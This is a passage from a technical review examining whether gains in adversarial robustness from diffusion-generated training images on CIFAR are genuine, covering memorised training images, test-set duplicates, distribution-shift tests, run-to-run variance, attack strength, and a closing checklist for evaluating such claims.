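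The link between similarity and robustness could arise because some images are more typical than others. An ordinary side view of a car closely resembles others in any large set of car pictures, and it is probably easier to learn than a car seen from an odd angle. An experiment by Sehwag and colleagues suggests that general realism also matters, even when nobody matches the images to particular test photographs. They sorted 6 million DDPM images into ten equal groups using a discriminator's score for how close each was to real images, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the original photographs. Robust test accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the most and least realistic groups.

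A better experiment would split the test set in half, train on the synthetic images closest to one half, and measure robustness on both halves. If the classifier were more robust on the half used to choose the images, then similarity to particular test images would contribute to the gain. Equal robustness on both halves would mean that the chosen images are good training examples in general.

### Copied training photographs

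Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and generated 65,536 images from each. Among these roughly one million images, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5 per cent of the training set.

Finding copies is harder than it sounds, because two pictures of empty blue sky are almost identical even if neither is a copy. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the distance to the nearest training photograph with the distances to other close ones:

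$$\ell(\hat x, x) = \frac{\|\hat x - x\|_2}{0.5 \times \text{mean distance from } \hat x \text{ to its 50 nearest training photographs}}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the generated image and $x$ is a training photograph. A value below 1 means that $x$ is less than half as far from $\hat x$ as the 50 nearest photographs are on average. In one of the paper's examples, the nearest photograph was 0.07 away and almost all the others were more than 0.2 away, which indicates a copy. In another, the nearest was 0.06 away, but many other pictures of sky were about as close, so the small distance does not indicate a copy.

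*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this method needs a known, searchable training set. This limits its use for stealing private data, but anyone training a classifier on CIFAR-10 already has the photographs and can run the check.

The models tended to copy the same photographs. According to *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025), this implies that copying depends mainly on the dataset and the individual images. Duplicate photographs may be one cause, since CIFAR-10 contains many of them and Carlini and colleagues found that duplication was a major factor in copying by Stable Diffusion, a much larger model.

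Better generators may copy more. Carlini and colleagues also tried to identify a diffusion model's training photographs by measuring how well the model removed noise from them. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, they identified 7 per cent of the training photographs when the model's FID was poor and nearly all of them when its FID was best. This shows that models with better FIDs retain more information about individual photographs, but a model can do so without generating copies. EDM has a better FID than these models but trained on twice as many photographs, so its copying rate could be higher or lower than theirs.

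Copies of training photographs in the synthetic set wouldn't inflate the test score, because the classifier already trains on the originals. They would make the set slightly less useful, because they add no new images. A copied *test* photograph would leak test data into training, but that could happen only if the generator had trained on that photograph, which is a risk with generators trained on external data.

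### Duplicates in CIFAR itself

Some test photographs have near-duplicates in the original training set. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a network's features to find the nearest training photograph to each test photograph, then inspected the pairs by eye. They counted as duplicates exact copies, different versions of the same shot, and pictures so similar that a person notices the difference only at a second glance. On CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had such a duplicate, and on CIFAR-100, 891 did.

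Ordinary networks classify these images very easily. A ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 duplicates, although it got 5.3 per cent of the whole test set wrong. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photographs and released the results as ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. Across six architectures, the mean error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but their ranking hardly changed.

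They didn't test adversarially trained networks, but we can calculate the largest possible effect. Suppose a network with 63.35 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 resists every attack on the 286 duplicates. Its accuracy on the other images is then 62.3 per cent, so the duplicates add at most about 1.1 points. For the CIFAR-100 record of 42.67 per cent, the same calculation gives 37.1 per cent on the other images, so the duplicates add at most about 5.6 points.

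The duplicates should affect the *gain* from synthetic images much less. A network trained without synthetic images sees the same original photographs, and sees each one more often, so it probably benefits from the duplicates at least as much. Running the public classifiers on the ciFAIR test sets would check this without new training.

The number of duplicates depends heavily on the definition. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes removing 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. A looser definition from earlier work would have removed nearly 14 million images, almost none of them true duplicates. Pan and colleagues' term "near-duplicates" needs the same care, because images with similar features can show quite different scenes. Because collections of external photographs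 can contain thousands of duplicates of test images, training on them carries a more direct risk of leakage than training on synthetic images, unless researchers remove the duplicates first.

### New photographs and corrupted images

A new test set addresses the worries about both similarity and duplicates. Li, Wang and colleagues (*OODRobustBench*, 2023) tested 706 robust models on images that differ from their training data. For CIFAR-10, they used four other image collections with the same classes, including CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. They also used 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity.

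If $r$ is a network's robust accuracy on the original test set, in per cent, its expected robust accuracy is

$$0.64\,r - 6.30 \quad\text{on the new collections}, \qquad 0.79\,r - 4.16 \quad\text{on corrupted images}.$$

The lines fit very closely, with $R^2$ values of 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. If synthetic images improved classifiers only on the CIFAR-10 test set, networks trained on them would fall well below these lines.

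The table compares several networks with the average of the two lines. Robust accuracies are percentages, measured against attacks of the type used in training. The last column gives each network's distance from the trend in percentage points.

| Training | Original test images | New and corrupted images | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping, no added images | 53.52 | 32.07 | −1.0 |
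| TRADES, no added images | 52.68 | 31.68 | −0.8 |
| 500,000 external photographs | 59.80 | 36.74 | −0.8 |
| 100 million DDPM images | 66.24 | 42.76 | +0.6 |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million EDM images | 67.34 | 42.34 | −0.6 |
| WRN-70-16, 50 million EDM images | 70.76 | 44.49 | −0.9 |

The networks trained on synthetic images are no further below the trend than those trained without them. On the original test images, the WRN-28-10 scores 13.8 points higher than it does with early-stopped PGD training. On the new and corrupted images it scores 10.3 points higher, so about three quarters of the improvement carries over. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues found that added data, real or synthetic, made networks slightly more robust on shifted images than their scores on unshifted images predicted.

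This is the best available evidence that the gain doesn't come mostly from similarity to the test set. It can't rule out a small effect, because differences of half a point are within the rounding of the published lines, and the corrupted images are altered versions of the original test photographs. The new collections avoid the second problem, and the fit is just as close there.

Robust accuracy on shifted images is still low. If the trend held, a network with perfect robustness on the original test set would reach only 66 per cent on new and corrupted images. Average robust accuracy fell by 30 points in fog and by 32 at altered contrast, but by only 9 under Gaussian noise. One network, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise despite scoring well on the ordinary test.

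Colour may be a particular weakness of adversarial training. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarially fine-tuning ResNet-50s improved generalisation across structural changes but not across colour distributions. Those experiments didn't isolate the effect of synthetic images.

Average robust accuracy could also rise while one class gets worse, since a generator may draw one class badly or a labelling classifier may confuse two classes. The CIFAR-10 duplicates are spread unevenly across classes too, with 59 among the frogs and 11 among the cats, so they can inflate some classes' scores more than others. Reporting robust accuracy for each class would require no extra attacks.

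### Checkpoints and repeated runs

Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images avoids the upward bias of picking the one with the best test score, because chance gains on the held-out images don't carry over to the test images. With only 1,024 held-out images, robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the chosen checkpoint may not be the best one, but its test score is still unbiased.

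With a million synthetic images, the bias from choosing the checkpoint by its test score would be small. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 scored 64.61 per cent against PGD-40 at the checkpoint chosen on held-out images, and its highest test score at any epoch was 64.67. The bias can be larger when robust accuracy rises and falls sharply, as it does without synthetic images, but it is still far below 9 points.

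Variation between runs matters more when the claimed gain is small. Across five runs with a million images, Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points for robust accuracy and 0.15 points for clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, the difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about $0.12 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.17$ points. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, chance alone could easily produce a difference of almost half a point.

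The variation also depends on the setting. Huang and colleagues measured standard deviations in robust accuracy of 0.03 to 0.20 points on CIFAR-10 over three runs with alignment to the diffusion model. On ImageNet, the standard deviations reached 0.23 points for the attack used in training and 0.92 for an $\ell_2$ attack. Repeating the training on one synthetic set does not measure the variation between sets from the same generator. Differences between laboratories can be larger still. Debenedetti and colleagues' attempted reproduction fell 3.66 points short, and the shortfall is unexplained.

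### A weak attack can change the ranking

PGD-40 can overestimate the robustness of two methods and also rank them differently from AutoAttack. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of EDM sampling steps, training with class-conditional images made in ten steps gave 66.21 per cent accuracy against PGD-40, and images made in 20 steps gave 64.61 per cent. Against AutoAttack the order was reversed, with 62.81 per cent for ten steps and 63.35 per cent for 20. The 66.21 may be a misprint, since the results for 15 to 40 steps all lie between 64.4 and 64.7, but a reader who saw only the PGD column would have no reason to doubt it.

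Going from no synthetic images to a million produced the main gain, raising the best robust accuracy by 9.0 points against both PGD-40 and AutoAttack. If the images had merely made gradients less useful to an attacker, the gain against PGD-40 should have been larger than the gain against AutoAttack. Li and colleagues also separately tested two of the released networks and got scores within 0.1 points of the published ones.

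AutoAttack is less reliable for methods that alter a network after training or combine several networks, and it can overstate their robustness. Such methods need an attack designed for them, as the fall in MeanSparse's scores showed. Testing can also understate robustness, because some attacked images no longer show their original class and a network marked wrong on them may be right.

### Attacks not used in training

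Huang and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ versions of AutoAttack to test CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Robust accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Synthetic images | Epochs | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27 | 62.28 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35 | 66.70 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 | 70.25 |
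| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69 | 69.78 |
| Modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.07 | 68.71 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41 | 70.08 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31 | 72.00 |

Moving from the WRN-28-10 with 20 million images to the WRN-70-16 with 50 million raises $\ell_\infty$ robustness by 3.4 points but lowers $\ell_2$ robustness by half a point. The number of images, the network and the length of training all change between these rows, so the extra images may not be the cause. When the architecture stays the same, more images and longer training raise both accuracies, by 4.0 and 3.6 points for the WRN-28-10 and by 4.9 and 1.9 points for the ViT-B/2.

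The larger network is the more likely cause. Li and colleagues tested the same two WideResNets against six unseen attacks: a larger $\ell_\infty$ budget, an $\ell_2$ attack, and four others, such as shifting colours or slightly bending the image. Average accuracy rose only from 35.26 to 35.80 per cent. Across a wider set of models, they found that increasing network size greatly improved robustness to the training attack but only slightly improved robustness to unseen ones.

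Synthetic images seem to help against unseen attacks, but less than against the training attack. The early-stopped PGD network without added images averaged 27.89 per cent on the six attacks, 7.4 points below the WRN-28-10 with 20 million images. Under the training attack, the difference was 13.8 points. Li and colleagues found that real photographs improved robustness to unseen attacks slightly more than synthetic images did, after allowing for differences in ordinary robustness.

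Other changes to training can matter more. A 2020 network by Pang and colleagues, which used hypersphere embedding, averaged 46.20 per cent on the unseen attacks although its ordinary robust accuracy was only 53.84 per cent. Researchers have tested these unseen attacks less thoroughly than AutoAttack, so part of that advantage could reflect weak attacks. Training against the expected attack also helps greatly. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 against $\ell_2$ attacks, and it reached 83.63 per cent at nearly the same $\ell_2$ budget, 13 points more than their best WRN-28-10 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

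### A checklist for new claims

1. Find out which images the generator, the labelling classifier and any pretrained weights trained on.
2. Compare the network with an early-stopped baseline of the same architecture, preferably one that also uses weight averaging and CutMix.
3. Look for robust accuracy at both the best and final checkpoints, and check that the researchers chose the best one on held-out images.
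4. Treat differences of less than half a point between single CIFAR-10 runs as possible chance.
5. Rely on AutoAttack rather than PGD, and ask for an adaptive attack if the method changes how the finished classifier works.
6. Check clean accuracy at the same checkpoint, against both the robust baseline and an ordinarily trained network.
7. If the researchers selected synthetic images, make sure they didn't use the test set to do so, and compare the result with a random selection of the same size.
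8. Look for results on new photographs, on an attack not used in training, and for each class separately.
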